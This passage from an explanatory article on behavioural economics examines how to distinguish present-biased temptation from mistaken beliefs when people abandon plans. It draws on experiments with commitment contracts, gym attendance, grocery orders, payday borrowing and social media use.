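| How hard the first is, where 10% harder predicts a second about 15% harder | 5 | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| How hard the first is, where 10% harder predicts a second about 5% harder | −3 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Every row fits the same choices exactly. An analyst could reject the row with a β of 8.17 as implausible, because it would mean caring about later evenings eight times as much as about the present one. The first three rows are harder to dismiss, and their β values range from 0.41, which implies severe temptation, to 1.11, which implies a slight bias towards the future.

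Strack and Taubinsky found the same problem in real data when they re-examined a 2015 experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger on the timing of work. Even after they set aside the most extreme 20 percent of the individual estimates, the choices were compatible with any average β from 0.66 to 1.12.

### Putting a price on the options

Strack and Taubinsky propose to solve this by measuring how strongly people prefer an option against something whose value to them stays the same between the plan and the revision. Money paid at a later date is the obvious candidate. In the snack example, the researcher would ask a person, both in advance and on the day, how much of a later payment they would give up to get the snack they prefer.

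Suppose the person would give up $1 in advance to have the healthy snack. On the day, they would give up $1 for the unhealthy snack with probability 0.8 and $5 for the healthy one with probability 0.2. The average price they put on having the healthy snack is then

0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20

A consistent person with correct expectations would also have offered $0.20 in advance, because the advance price should equal the average of the later ones. This person offered $1, so taste shocks they correctly foresaw cannot fully explain the change.

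This works only if a dollar is worth as much to a hungry person as to a full one, and if the sums are small enough that each extra dollar is worth about the same. The payment should also arrive on the same later date whichever day the person makes the choice. Large sums would be less suitable, since someone who gets an unexpected bill during the week may value money more. Work that a person must do in a year's time could replace money as the yardstick, because little is likely to happen in one week that would change how much of a burden they expect it to be.

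Strack and Taubinsky think the transcription experiment by Augenblick and Rabin plausibly meets these conditions, since it had people weigh work against modest later payments. If temptation is the only thing that changes, people should demand 1/β times as much for an extra task once the work is immediate. With a β of 0.83, that is about 20 percent more.

But a mistaken belief can produce the same gap in prices. Strack and Taubinsky's test compares the advance price with the true average of the later prices, so a person can fail it by using the wrong probabilities. They note that overoptimism and the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long tasks will take, count as violations of consistency in their framework. Here are two people, with invented numbers, who would fail the test by the same amount.

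| | Tempted | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of feeling overfull | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| Chance they expect in advance | 1 in 5 | 1 in 3 |
| Price for the healthy snack in advance | ⅕ × $5.80 − ⅘ × $0.20 = $1 | ⅓ × $5 − ⅔ × $1 = $1 |
| Average price on the day | ⅕ × $5 − ⅘ × $1 = $0.20 | ⅕ × $5 − ⅘ × $1 = $0.20 |

For the tempted person, having the unhealthy snack within reach adds 80 cents to its appeal. Without this temptation, they would value it only 20 cents more than the healthy one on an ordinary day, and $5.80 less when overfull. The mistaken person feels no such temptation but expects to be overfull too often. Pricing therefore rules out taste shocks that people foresee correctly, but not mistaken belief. To tell these two people apart, a researcher would also have to ask each how likely they are to feel overfull, and compare the answers with how often they actually do.

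On an ordinary day, even the tempted person is right to switch to the unhealthy snack, because without temptation they would still value it 20 cents more than the alternative. Even an accurate measure of average present bias is therefore not enough to show that a particular change of mind was a mistake.

### Reversals that do favour temptation

Strack and Taubinsky still see some value in revision experiments. People in most of these experiments move towards immediate gratification, and Strack and Taubinsky doubt that this is a coincidence. Taste shocks could explain this pattern only if the rare but strong preferences happened to favour the healthy snack or the early start on work in study after study. Mistaken belief explains it more easily, because people who are generally too optimistic about their future energy and free time will also keep revising their plans in the same direction.

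Present bias changes only immediate choices, while information usually arrives more gradually, so it helps to know whether a person changes their mind only when the option is immediate. Temptation is a better explanation if Ana still intends on Thursday night to go to the gym and changes her mind only on Friday evening than if her plan weakens through the week as her work piles up. In the transcription experiment, the drop in work also came only when the work was immediate. But hunger and tiredness may also appear only at the last moment, so the comparison is most informative when the person's condition is the same for both choices, as Read and van Leeuwen tried to ensure with hunger.

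A reversal is also more informative if the same person keeps making it. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) studied this in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* with 389 customers of two grocery stores in low-income parts of Chicago and Los Angeles. Customers ordered $10 worth of food for free delivery a week later, choosing from ten kinds of fruit and vegetables and ten sweets and salty snacks. At the door, the delivery person made them a surprise offer to exchange up to four items. Before the researchers introduced any option to give up exchanges, 46 percent of customers made at least one. Of the exchanges that changed the balance between the two kinds of food, 86 percent reduced the share of fruit and vegetables.

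Some people were more prone to this than others, but not by much. Among 182 customers who could make exchanges throughout, the correlation between exchanging at earlier and later deliveries was 0.33. Among 85 Los Angeles customers who received two surprise offers a week apart, it was 0.20. Squaring these correlations suggests that stable differences between people explain only 4 to 11 percent of the variation in who exchanges. Strack and Taubinsky take this as evidence that taste shocks and new information matter a great deal.

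A weak correlation between two occasions can still reflect a real tendency, since one delivery is a very noisy measure of a person. If the correlation between any two weeks were 0.2, a standard formula for combining repeated measurements implies that people's averages over twenty weeks would correlate at about 0.83 with their averages over another twenty. Researchers could therefore use long records to identify the people who regularly abandon their plans. The records alone would not show why, because someone may overestimate every week how much they will feel like cooking vegetables.

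Sadoff and colleagues also looked for circumstances that might explain the exchanges. In Los Angeles, customers who had become very hungry since ordering were hardly more likely to exchange food (a correlation of 0.07), and having more children present at delivery made almost no difference (0.03). They also included mostly perishable snacks there, in case fruit had looked bruised on arrival, and found similar results. These checks make several specific taste shocks less likely, but they cannot rule out changes that nobody measured.

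Using a statistical model, they reject the hypothesis that preferences were consistent and estimate that the value of fruit and vegetables fell by about 25 percent between ordering and delivery. However, the model assumes that random shocks to each food follow the same distribution on both occasions, so any average shift counts as a change in preferences. Strack and Taubinsky prove that if every option is sometimes a person's favourite, as this model implies, some other pattern of shocks would lead a consistent person to make the same choices.

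Finally, an observer can see whether people switch back when the option is postponed. Suppose that on Friday evening, just after Ana has decided to stay at home, the gym offers her a place two hours later, when she will be just as tired. For tempted Ana, the effort of 8 is no longer immediate, so going is worth 0.7 × (10 − 8) = 1.4 and she accepts. Mistaken Ana now knows that the effort is 11, so going is still worth −1 and she declines. The delay has to be short, because a taste shock could produce the same return to the original plan if it has time to pass. By the following week, mistaken Ana may be rested, and a hungry person will have eaten.

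The grocery deliveries came fairly close to this test, because customers ordered the next week's food just after making their exchanges. People who had learned that they wanted fewer vegetables could have ordered fewer. Yet of the 34 Los Angeles customers who exchanged something at the first delivery and received a second surprise offer, 28 exchanged something again. This suggests that if a mistaken belief caused their first exchanges, one delivery was not enough to correct it. The evidence is weakened, though, by the 29 of 51 customers who exchanged nothing the first time but something the second time, perhaps because they now expected the offer and ordered with less care.

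## Choosing to be bound in advance

Sadoff and colleagues also let their grocery customers give up the right to exchange food at the door, and about a third did. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) lists 33 studies that offered people a commitment device of this kind, with take-up ranging from 4 to 93 percent. Someone who trusts their own later choices gains nothing by giving up options, so economists have often treated demand for commitment as the clearest sign that a person is tempted and knows it.

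### Why a wish to be bound points to temptation

Suppose that on Monday a gym offers Ana a contract with the same terms as her friend's forfeit. If she skips Friday's visit, she immediately loses something worth 2. Any immediate penalty above 1 is enough to get her to go. Whether she wants the contract on Monday depends on what she expects to do without it.

| | Expects to do without the contract | Value of the contract on Monday |
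|---|---|---|
| Tempted and aware | Skip | 0.7 × (10 − 8) = 1.4 |
| Tempted and naive | Go | 0 |
| Mistaken about the effort | Go | 0 |
| Knows that the effort is 7 three times in four and 11 the fourth | Go three times in four | ¼ × (10 − 11) = −0.25 |

Aware Ana would pay up to 1.4 for the contract, while mistaken Ana would pay nothing because she expects to go anyway. In the last row, Ana would refuse even a free contract, because it would push her into going on the one Friday in four when she is better off at home.

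Paying for the contract therefore distinguishes aware Ana from mistaken Ana, although both plan to go and then skip. But naive Ana refuses for the same reason as mistaken Ana. Suppose that one tempted person in five is aware and buys the contract, and that mistaken people never buy it. A purchase would then show that the buyer is tempted, while a refusal would have a likelihood ratio, for temptation over mistake, of 0.8 ÷ 1 = 0.8, which hardly changes the odds. If most tempted people are as naive as the transcription experiment suggests, most of them will refuse.

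People can also end up bound without seeking commitment. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, argues that naive people may choose a restrictive organisation because its members have done well in the past. Membership alone is therefore poor evidence that people are aware of their own self-control problems.

### Expecting to judge differently later

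Even a person who pays to be bound may have a reason other than present bias. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, imagine a runner, Rachel, who is about to start a ten-mile training session and signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. She may expect to give in to temptation, but she may also expect to judge the costs and benefits of running differently halfway round, and think that her judgement before the run is better.

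Rachel could be wrong about that. Bryan and colleagues point out that while she is running, she probably knows more about how much it hurts, and that people may forget pain as time passes. Her two choices conflict, and the choices alone do not show which was better informed.

The same thing could happen if Ana had no present bias. Suppose she believes on Monday that the effort will be 8 but that on Friday she will wrongly think it is 11. She would pay up to 2 for the contract. If the effort really is 11, she bought the contract because of a false belief, and it makes her go when she should have stayed at home. Paying to be bound is evidence that a person expects to disagree with their later self. To find out why, an observer would have to ask her what she thinks Friday will be like and what she expects to think of it when it comes.

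Some people bind themselves because of others, for instance to keep savings out of reach of a spouse or relatives. Bryan and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of a commitment device, and conclude that identifying one requires knowing the person's motive. A person may also have more than one motive. In laboratory tasks involving effort or waiting, *Conquering the inner couch potato* found that decisions to precommit fitted a wish to maximise motivation better than a wish to guard against failures of willpower. People can also commit themselves by avoiding facts that would weaken their resolve.

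### Why aware people may refuse too

Commitment can harm anyone who is unsure how much effort it will require. Suppose Friday's effort is equally likely to be anything from 0 up to some maximum, and a contract would force aware Ana to go in every case. The contract helps her when the effort is between 7 and 10, because temptation would otherwise keep her at home, and harms her when it is above 10. If the maximum is 13, the gains and losses cancel out. She would accept the contract if the maximum were 12 and refuse it if the maximum were 14, even though her temptation and her awareness of it are the same in both cases.

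Replacing the binding contract with a penalty would not help. Carrera and colleagues show that when effort is spread evenly like this, a binding contract is at least as attractive as any penalty. They calculate that someone with a perceived beta of 0.8 or more would want no contract at all if the effort exceeded the benefit at least one time in five.

Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, calculates how much a deadline is worth to a person with a beta of 0.7 who has an errand to do. In one example, the errand costs between $0 and $40 on a given day, with an average of $20, and each day of delay costs another $5. A person who is fully aware of their bias and free to choose the day waits until the errand costs less than about $15. They end up paying about $16 on average, including the cost of delay. A deadline on the first day would raise that average to $20,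 so they prefer to have no deadline, even though they know they will procrastinate.

In this model, the person wants the deadline only if a day's delay costs between about $11 and $37. Above that range, they would do the errand at once anyway. Even within it, the deadline saves them at most about $2, so a set-up cost of $5 in money or trouble would deter them. Naivety narrows the range to between about $15 and $27 if the person believes their beta is 0.85, and if they believe it is 1, they never want the deadline. Laibson calls commitment "a hothouse flower" that survives only under special conditions.

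This makes high take-up in experiments puzzling. If theory predicts that even aware people will often refuse, some of those who accept may have other reasons.

### Contracts to go to the gym more, or less

Carrera and colleagues tested this with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Participants chose between $80 for certain and $80 paid only if they went to the gym on at least 8, 12 or 16 days in the next four weeks. The conditional payment was no larger, so its only possible advantage was that it would get them to go. Participants also chose between $80 for certain and $80 paid only if they went on fewer than 8, 12 or 16 days.

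| Days in four weeks | Chose the contract to go at least this often | Chose the contract to go less often than this | Share of those choosing "at least" who also chose "less often" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 | 32% | 27% | 43% |

The first column may overstate how many people are aware of temptation, because nearly half the people who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often, with the same threshold. Wanting one of these contracts might be sensible, but wanting both makes no sense as a way of controlling oneself. People who accepted one were also more likely than average to accept the other.

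Carrera and colleagues attribute this mainly to errors in judging a contract's value, though some participants may simply have liked saying yes. When few people want an option, random errors in a yes-or-no choice raise the share who accept it. If 5 percent of people want a contract and 10 percent of choices are mistakes, 14 percent will accept it (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1).

Inattention does not explain the results well. Given a choice between a payment and nothing, only 1.8 percent of participants chose nothing, and excluding everyone who failed a check reduced demand for the "less often" contracts only from 31 to 30 percent. Participants also did not confuse the two kinds of contract. Those who expected to make frequent visits thought they were less likely to meet the terms of the "less often" contracts and more likely to meet those of the other kind. FORRT's *Who Chooses Commitment?*, an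 entry in an online register of replications, lists a 2024 re-analysis of the data that confirmed all the main results.

This greatly weakens the evidence from a single acceptance. Suppose people accept any contract at roughly the rate at which participants accepted the middle contract to go less often, which was 31 percent. Mistaken Ana would then accept a contract to go more often with a probability of about 0.31. Even if aware Ana were certain to accept, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.31, or about 3. The true ratio could be higher, because some participants may have had good reason to want less time at the gym.

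Take-up also had little to do with how tempted people were or how aware they were of it. The estimated beta was 0.50 for those who accepted the 12-day contract and 0.55 for all participants. The more participants overestimated their future attendance, the more likely they were to accept a contract to go more often. If awareness drove demand, they would have been less likely to accept.

To test awareness directly, the researchers randomly gave some participants information before they chose. In the more effective version, participants saw a graph of their visits over the past 20 weeks, estimated their weekly average from it, and learned that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This lowered their forecasts and cut the share who took the contracts to go more often by 8 percentage points, from about 52 percent. This is probably because people who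 expect more temptation also expect to miss the target and lose the $80 more often.

When Carrera and colleagues assigned the 12-day contract at random, it increased gym visits by 3.5 among people who had wanted it and by 4.0 among those who had not. So even if a contract gets people to the gym, that does not show they wanted it because of temptation. About 35 percent of those who wanted the contract and received it still missed the target.

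### How much people value a change in their own behaviour

Carrera and colleagues propose a different measure, the behaviour change premium. Suppose a gym member expects to make 8 visits in the next four weeks, and a researcher offers her a small payment for each visit. If she has no temptation, each extra dollar per visit should be worth about $8 to her. The extra dollar may also prompt another visit or so, but without it she would have judged that visit just short of worthwhile, so it adds almost nothing to the value of the offer. If she is tempted and knows it, she should value the extra dollar at more than $8, because it will get her to make visits that she wants to make but expects to skip.

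The premium for each extra dollar is

(increase in what she would pay for the offer ÷ increase in the payment per visit) − average number of visits she expects at the two payment levels

In the beta-delta model, this is approximately

(1 − β̂) × (benefit of a visit + payment per visit) × extra visits expected per extra dollar

where the payment is the midpoint between the two levels. For example, suppose she expects 8 visits without a payment and 9 with $1 per visit. Without temptation, the offer is worth $8.50 to her. If a visit brings a later benefit of $10 and she expects to have a beta of 0.8, the premium is 0.2 × $10.50 × 1 = $2.10, and the offer is worth $10.60.

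Mistaken belief alone produces neither a premium nor a gap between what people want to do and what they predict they will do. A member who underestimates how busy she will be might expect 12 visits and make only 7, but she would value an extra dollar per visit at about $12, the amount she expects to earn. A fully naive tempted person has no premium either, because she doesn't expect to need the incentive.

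The gym members forecast their visits at payments of $1 to $12 per visit and stated how much each offer was worth to them, under rules that made honest valuations the best strategy. At $1 per visit, they expected to make 12.92 visits on average, and so earn $12.92, but they valued the offer at $18.30. Some of this excess may reflect a liking for any incentive, so Carrera and colleagues prefer an estimate based only on increases from $1 upwards, which gives an average premium of $1.20 for each extra dollar. Participants expected an extra dollar to bring 0.67 more visits, so they valued getting themselves to the gym at about $1.78 per additional visit.

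The premium behaved more like a measure of awareness than contract take-up did. The information that reduced demand for contracts raised the premium by $1.36, compared with a premium of $0.66 in the group that didn't receive it. People who expected a payment not to change their behaviour had a premium of about zero, as they should. But the measure is too noisy to be much use for one person. A third of the individual figures were negative, and a person's premiums at different payment levels had an average correlation of only 0.17. An observer could use the premium to learn whether a group expects to be tempted, but would need many more answers from Ana to learn the same about her.

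### What the premium leaves open

Without a payment, participants expected to make 11.5 visits but made about 7.2. Combining forecasts, valuations and attendance, Carrera and colleagues estimate an average beta of 0.55 and a perceived beta of 0.84. Participants therefore foresaw about 36 percent of their present bias, considerably more than those in Augenblick and Rabin's transcription experiment did.

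The perceived beta comes largely from the premium, and misjudged effort does not easily imitate it. The actual beta is less secure, because it depends on attributing the whole gap between forecasts and attendance to naivety. In their model, a group that was right about its own temptation but wrong about the effort would give the same answers and make the same visits:

| | Partly naive about temptation | Wrong about the effort |
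|---|---|---|
| Perceived beta | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Actual beta | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Average effort expected | $14.81 | $14.81 |
| Average effort met | $14.81 | $22.62 |
| Visits expected without a payment | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Visits made without a payment | 8.4 | 8.4 |

The two groups behave identically because making every visit about 50% harder reduces attendance exactly as much as lowering beta from 0.84 to 0.55.

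Carrera and colleagues answer this objection with the information experiment. They argue that if participants had misjudged the effort, information about their past visits would not have raised the premium as it did. The estimated beta would probably have changed too, yet it was 0.54 with and without the information. This is good evidence that the information made participants expect more temptation, but weaker evidence that they were right to expect it. Someone who learns that she goes to the gym less than she thought may blame her willpower when the real reason was a busy month, and this would also raise the premium without changing the estimated beta.

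### Ranking menus

So far, aware people have wanted commitment because they expected to give in. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed in 2001 that people may also want it because resisting is unpleasant. Their test asks a person to rank sets of options, called menus, before choosing from one. For someone who would rather eat an apple than a brownie, the possible rankings include these:

| What she expects if both are available | Ranking of the menus |
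|---|---|
| To choose the apple without difficulty | Apple only = both > brownie only |
| To give in to the brownie | Apple only > both = brownie only |
| To choose the apple, but with a struggle | Apple only > both > brownie only |
| To learn later which she would enjoy more | Both > apple only or brownie only |

A person who wrongly believes she will want the apple on the day sees no harm in having the brownie available, so she has the first ranking. Ranking "apple only" above "both" therefore suggests that a person expects to be tempted, much as paying for a contract does.

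In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) used the test with 120 people at New York University. They watched a four-digit number that changed every second and reported it at five random moments, earning $2 for each correct report. The temptation was a strange true story written by someone else in the room. Anyone who read it could be paid for only four of the five reports. Before starting, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a choice during the task of whether to read it.

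About 36 percent had the ranking of someone who expects to resist with a struggle, compared with the 7.7 percent expected if everyone had ranked at random. Only 2.5 percent had the ranking that the beta-delta model predicts for a person who knows they will give in. Another 34 percent ranked having the choice first.

The ranking that suggests a struggle could also come from someone who thinks they might sometimes give in, so Toussaert asked participants what they expected to do. Nearly all those with this ranking predicted they would resist. A random draw then gave many of them the choice they had wanted to avoid. Only one of them read the story, compared with over 20 percent of the other participants who had a choice.

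These people said they felt tempted but never changed their minds, so no record of their actions would have revealed the temptation. Demand for commitment therefore need not predict a preference reversal, and an observer who saw one of these people abandon a plan on some other occasion should not assume that temptation was the reason. The strength of their preference is also uncertain. Only 58 percent of them, or about a fifth of all participants, would give up a little money or time to remove the story, and they were asked for at most 50 cents or ten minutes of extra work.

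### Savers who chose their own penalties

People who correctly foresee some temptation may still choose a commitment device that is too weak. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2020) offered low-income people a savings account that let them choose a plan of regular deposits and the penalty for breaking it. The account increased savings considerably on average, but 55 percent of those who opened one defaulted and paid the penalty. The penalty cost them one or two days' wages, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do You Know Your Future Self?*

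John suggests that many clients were partly aware of their temptation and therefore set penalties too low to overcome it. People who scored higher on measures of awareness were less likely to open an account, but they chose larger penalties and defaulted less often. Innovations for Poverty Action says more cautiously that the defaulters overestimated their self-control, underestimated how hard saving would be, or both.

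Either error could produce the same default. Two more versions of Ana each expect on Monday to be slightly tempted on Friday.

| | Overestimates her self-control | Underestimates the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Beta she expects to have | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Beta she has | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Effort she expects | 9 | 9 |
| Effort she meets | 9 | 10.5 |
| Value of going on Friday, as expected on Monday | 8.5 − 9 = −0.5 | 8.5 − 9 = −0.5 |
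| Value of going on Friday, as it turns out | 7 − 9 = −2 | 8.5 − 10.5 = −2 |
| Value of going without temptation | 10 − 9 = 1 | 10 − 10.5 = −0.5 |

Both accept a penalty of 1, which seems more than enough, then skip the visit and pay. Raising the penalty to 3 would get both to the gym but help only the first. Defaulting on a voluntary commitment is therefore evidence of some error in the plan. The observer still needs to find out how hard the task turned out to be to know whether a stronger commitment would help.

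### When a request to be bound is informative

An observer can learn much more from a person's request for a commitment if the person pays for it. Mistaken Ana values a contract at zero, so she has no reason to turn down a free one. In the 2015 experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 59 percent of participants accepted a commitment when it was free, but Toussaert reports that demand fell almost to zero at a price of 25 cents. The 59 percent may still have been tempted, since Laibson's calculations show that even an aware person may gain very little from a commitment.

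In *Alcohol and Self-Control*, a field experiment in India published in 2019, Frank Schilbach found that some people would give up money for an incentive to stay sober. Participants could choose between a guaranteed payment and the same payment on condition that they stayed sober, and Carrera and colleagues report that 31 to 55 percent chose the conditional payment. Laibson and Toussaert name this experiment as an exception to the rule that people will not pay for commitment. Someone who wrongly expected to stay sober without help would have had no reason to give up money for the incentive. Social pressure or confusion could still have influenced some of the choices, and Schilbach discusses both.

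Offering the opposite commitment, as the gym experiment did, also helps because a person who accepts both is probably not using either to control temptation. The comparison is better at exposing weak evidence of temptation than at producing strong evidence of it. Just over half of those who chose a contract to go to the gym more often turned down the matching contract to go less often, but their behaviour change premium was no higher than other participants'.

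Experience matters because first choices contain many errors. In *Self-Control at Work*, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) offered contracts to data-entry workers. As Carrera and colleagues describe the results, workers who showed signs of inconsistency were more likely to accept, but only after repeated exposure to the contracts. Breig and colleagues similarly look at demand for commitment after feedback. Experience should also distinguish the two Anas. After enough hard Fridays, mistaken Ana knows that the effort is 11, so she stops planning to go and has no use for a contract. Tempted Ana still thinks the visit is worth making, and if she has learned that she will skip it without a contract, she now has a reason to pay for one.

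If Ana keeps buying a contract that penalises only skipped visits, after months of seeing what it costs her and what her Fridays are like, temptation is by far the best explanation for why she buys it. But temptation may not explain why she skipped last Friday's visit, because the effort that day may really have been 11.

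## What people do after experience and after being told the facts

Experience corrects a mistaken belief slowly, over months of hard Fridays. A friend could speed this up by showing Ana how much effort her past visits took. Mistaken Ana would then stop planning to go, while tempted Ana would learn nothing new.

The friend could instead show them how often they planned a visit and then skipped it. Mistaken Ana might conclude Fridays are harder than she thought. Tempted Ana, if naive, might conclude she will be tempted again. That conclusion changes what she predicts, but not what she wants on Monday or does on Friday.

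Correcting a false belief about circumstances should therefore make a person's plans and actions match, while a tempted person who learns the facts should act as before and at most want commitment. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) predict something similar for people who foresee the future only roughly, who reverse their preferences but don't want commitment, and who seem more patient as they gain experience. When Ana sees a record of skipped visits, though, she has to work out the cause herself, and she may get it wrong.

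### Telling students what they had put off

Breig and colleagues ran the most direct test of this prediction, using the two-evening model described earlier. Undergraduates had ten tasks a week to divide between Monday and Wednesday evening. Each task meant moving 19 on-screen sliders to set positions and typically took 80 seconds. Students chose a split on Monday morning and chose again that evening, just before starting work. The morning choice had a one-in-five chance of counting. The researchers measured demand for commitment by how many extra tasks students would do to raise that chance to four in five.

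On the second Monday morning, the researchers told 109 of the 209 students, chosen at random, whether they had moved any tasks the previous Monday evening. They also compared each student's actual bedtimes with the predicted ones and asked why someone's choices might change during the day. The message was neutral in tone and did not mention commitment.

In the earlier example, two people each planned five tasks for the first evening and did four. One was tempted, with a beta of 0.75, and the other was mistaken, expecting demands of 2 but facing demands of 4. If the mistaken person now expects 4 on the first evening and still expects 2 on the second, they plan (10 + 2 − 4) ÷ 2 = 4 tasks and do four, so they no longer put anything off. The tempted person again plans five and does four.

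Without feedback, each task a student put off in the first week predicted 0.33 more tasks put off in the second. Feedback lowered that figure by 0.41, to about zero. It also seemed to increase commitment demand by 0.44 tasks for each task put off earlier, as expected if some students had learned that they were tempted. Breig and colleagues conclude that present bias cannot be the only source of the students' inconsistency.

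A tempted student could also respond to feedback by adopting a personal rule, such as never moving a task once she has chosen a split, though the model excludes this. Such a rule should make her do more on Monday evening, whereas mistaken students who learn that Mondays are busy should plan less on Monday morning. About 70 percent of the fall in deferral came from the morning plans, which favours corrected beliefs. But students planned 0.29 fewer tasks for each task put off earlier, with a standard error of 0.22, and this estimate is too imprecise to rule out personal rules. Students might also have planned less just to look consistent, but Breig and colleagues found that feedback did not make them more likely to stick exactly to their plans.

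The bedtime results are harder to interpret. On average, students went to bed 38 minutes later than they predicted. Feedback reduced the chance of a later-than-predicted bedtime by 13 percentage points, compared with a predicted 62 percent for the average student. But students had said when they expected to go to sleep, not when they wanted to. A student who became aware of her temptation would also predict a later bedtime, so better predictions fit both temptation and mistaken belief.

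### How common each cause was

Breig and colleagues also tried to classify individual students. They took each student who had moved tasks in the first week and then received feedback, and matched that student with a similar one who had received none. They then classified the student who received feedback by how that student's behaviour changed relative to the match. The numbers of students below are estimates based on the share of the whole sample that moved tasks.

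| Change relative to the matched student | Classified as | Share | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put off less work | Mistaken belief | 39% | About 13 |
| Wanted more commitment | Temptation | 25% | About 8 |
| Both | Both | 21% | About 7 |
| Neither | Neither | 15% | About 5 |

These shares are weak evidence of how common each cause is. Only 15 percent of students put off work in the first week, and another 15 percent moved work forward, which neither temptation nor excessive optimism predicts. That leaves about 33 students to classify. If both comparisons with the match were coin tosses, about a quarter of the students would fall into each category. With so few students, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in four.

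The average effects are better evidence because the researchers assigned the feedback at random. The effect on commitment is still less certain than the effect on deferral, because the analysis has no separate term for how commitment demand changed among students who had put off work but received no feedback. If students who put off work would have wanted more commitment in the second week even without feedback, the estimate of 0.44 includes that change. The estimate for deferral does not have this problem, but it is only just statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.044).

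### Whether experience removes the error

Outside experiments, people mostly have to learn from their own experience. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019), in *Learning about One's Self*, studied how well they do this. Their 187 participants could complete up to 40 screens of tedious work on each of two dates. Before the first date, participants gave themselves, on average, a 61.4 percent chance of completing at least 20 screens on the second. After the first date, they lowered this to 53.7 percent. On the second date, 43.6 percent of them completed at least 20 screens.

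The participants had learned about as much as they should have from one experience, but they were still too optimistic because their initial belief was so high. Of those who completed at least 20 screens on the first date, 73.3 percent did so on the second, compared with 9 percent of the others. By Bayes' rule, a person whose belief starts at 61.4 percent should therefore move to about 85 percent after a productive first date and about 17 percent after an unproductive one. The average, weighted by how often each happened, is about 54 percent.

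The gap between what participants wanted and what they did hardly changed between the two dates. The share who chose in advance to commit to at least 20 screens exceeded the share who completed them by 16.4 percentage points on the first date and 14.8 on the second. If participants had only misjudged the work, doing it once should have narrowed this gap more. The pattern looks more like people becoming aware that they are tempted, although some participants had a different task on the second date and could have misjudged that task too.

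Payday borrowers have had far more practice. A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday, and it typically costs $15 per $100 borrowed for two weeks. Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, asked 1,205 customers of a lender in Indiana how likely they were to borrow again within eight weeks. The average answer was 70 percent, and 74 percent of the comparison group did borrow again. Customers with three or fewer loans in the previous six months, roughly the least experienced quarter, underestimated their chances by 20 percentage points. The rest were right on average. The 103 experts the researchers surveyed guessed, on average, that borrowers would underestimate their chances by 30 points.

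Experienced borrowers correctly expected to borrow again. They could have done so because they lacked money, not because they were tempted, so the researchers also offered customers $100 for staying out of payday debt for eight weeks. Suppose someone who is not tempted and doesn't mind risk expects the offer to raise their chance of staying out of debt from 30 to 50 percent. The offer is worth about $40 to them, because the average of those two chances is 40 percent. Customers valued the offer 30 percent more than such calculations imply. Like the gym members, they seem to have wanted help changing their behaviour.

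However, the payday study compares different borrowers at a single point in time, so it cannot show that experience made anyone's predictions more accurate. People who found they had been too optimistic may be missing from the experienced group because they stopped borrowing.

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found a prediction error that persisted despite both experience and reminders. They followed about 2,000 American adults and measured how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Every three weeks, they reminded participants of their recent use and asked them to predict their use over the next three weeks. Participants in the comparison group underestimated their use in every survey, by an average of 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4 percent. Their use was fairly steady throughout, so an occasional unusual week does not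 explain the error well.

This error is small compared with the apparent effect of temptation. Participants who could set daily limits on their apps reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, and 78 percent of them set limits that restricted them. If the limits removed all of the temptation and had no other effect, then temptation had added 22 minutes a day. Participants had foreseen roughly 16 of those minutes, but without limits they still spent them on their apps.

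### Practice that changes behaviour

Experience may also help a tempted person resist, even if it corrects no belief about circumstances. Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, paid students at New York University to alphabetize long lists of words. One group of 81 had a week to do a single list, and another of 197 had two weeks to do up to three. The researchers assumed that students who described themselves as less conscientious were likely to be present-biased. These students finished later than the others when there was a single list, but the two kinds of student behaved very similarly when there were three.

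In an earlier version of the study (2014, revised 2018), Bisin and Hyndman fitted a model to students' finishing dates. They estimated a beta of 0.23 for present-biased students with one list and 1 for those with three. They infer that repeated tasks prompt people to control themselves, for example by making simple plans or setting mental deadlines. If so, a tempted person can start keeping to plans without having been mistaken about the task, and the personal rules that Breig and colleagues' model excludes become a more serious possibility.

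But no student did both versions, so the experiment does not show anyone gaining self-control through practice. The estimate of beta also depends on how the researchers measured delay. Many students started a list close to the deadline, made a mistake and ran out of time. When Bisin and Hyndman used attempt dates instead of completion dates, the estimated beta for a single list rose from 0.23 to 0.62. About half of what had looked like temptation may therefore have been overconfidence about getting the list right.

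### Why people repeat a mistake

Someone who makes the same wrong prediction year after year may still be honestly mistaken about their circumstances. They may not get useful feedback, or they may forget it or draw the wrong lesson from it.

Some choices keep people from finding out that their beliefs are wrong. If Ana stays at home because she believes exercise will damage her knee, she never learns that the knee is sound. Even when people could learn from what they did, they may not remember it well. Showing gym members a graph of their own past visits, together with other information, lowered their forecasts of future visits, which suggests that they had not been taking full account of their past attendance.

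People can also fail to learn about their own later choices when temptation plays no part. The University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which each participant made a decision whose outcome depended on what they would choose in a second stage. In the second stage, they almost always chose correctly and avoided a bad outcome. Yet in the first stage they kept deciding as if they might end up with it, and they hardly improved over 20 or more rounds. Kendall, one of the researchers, says they never used their own past choices to revise their first decision. It would be wrong to take their persistent error as a sign of temptation, because they would not have objected to their later choices.

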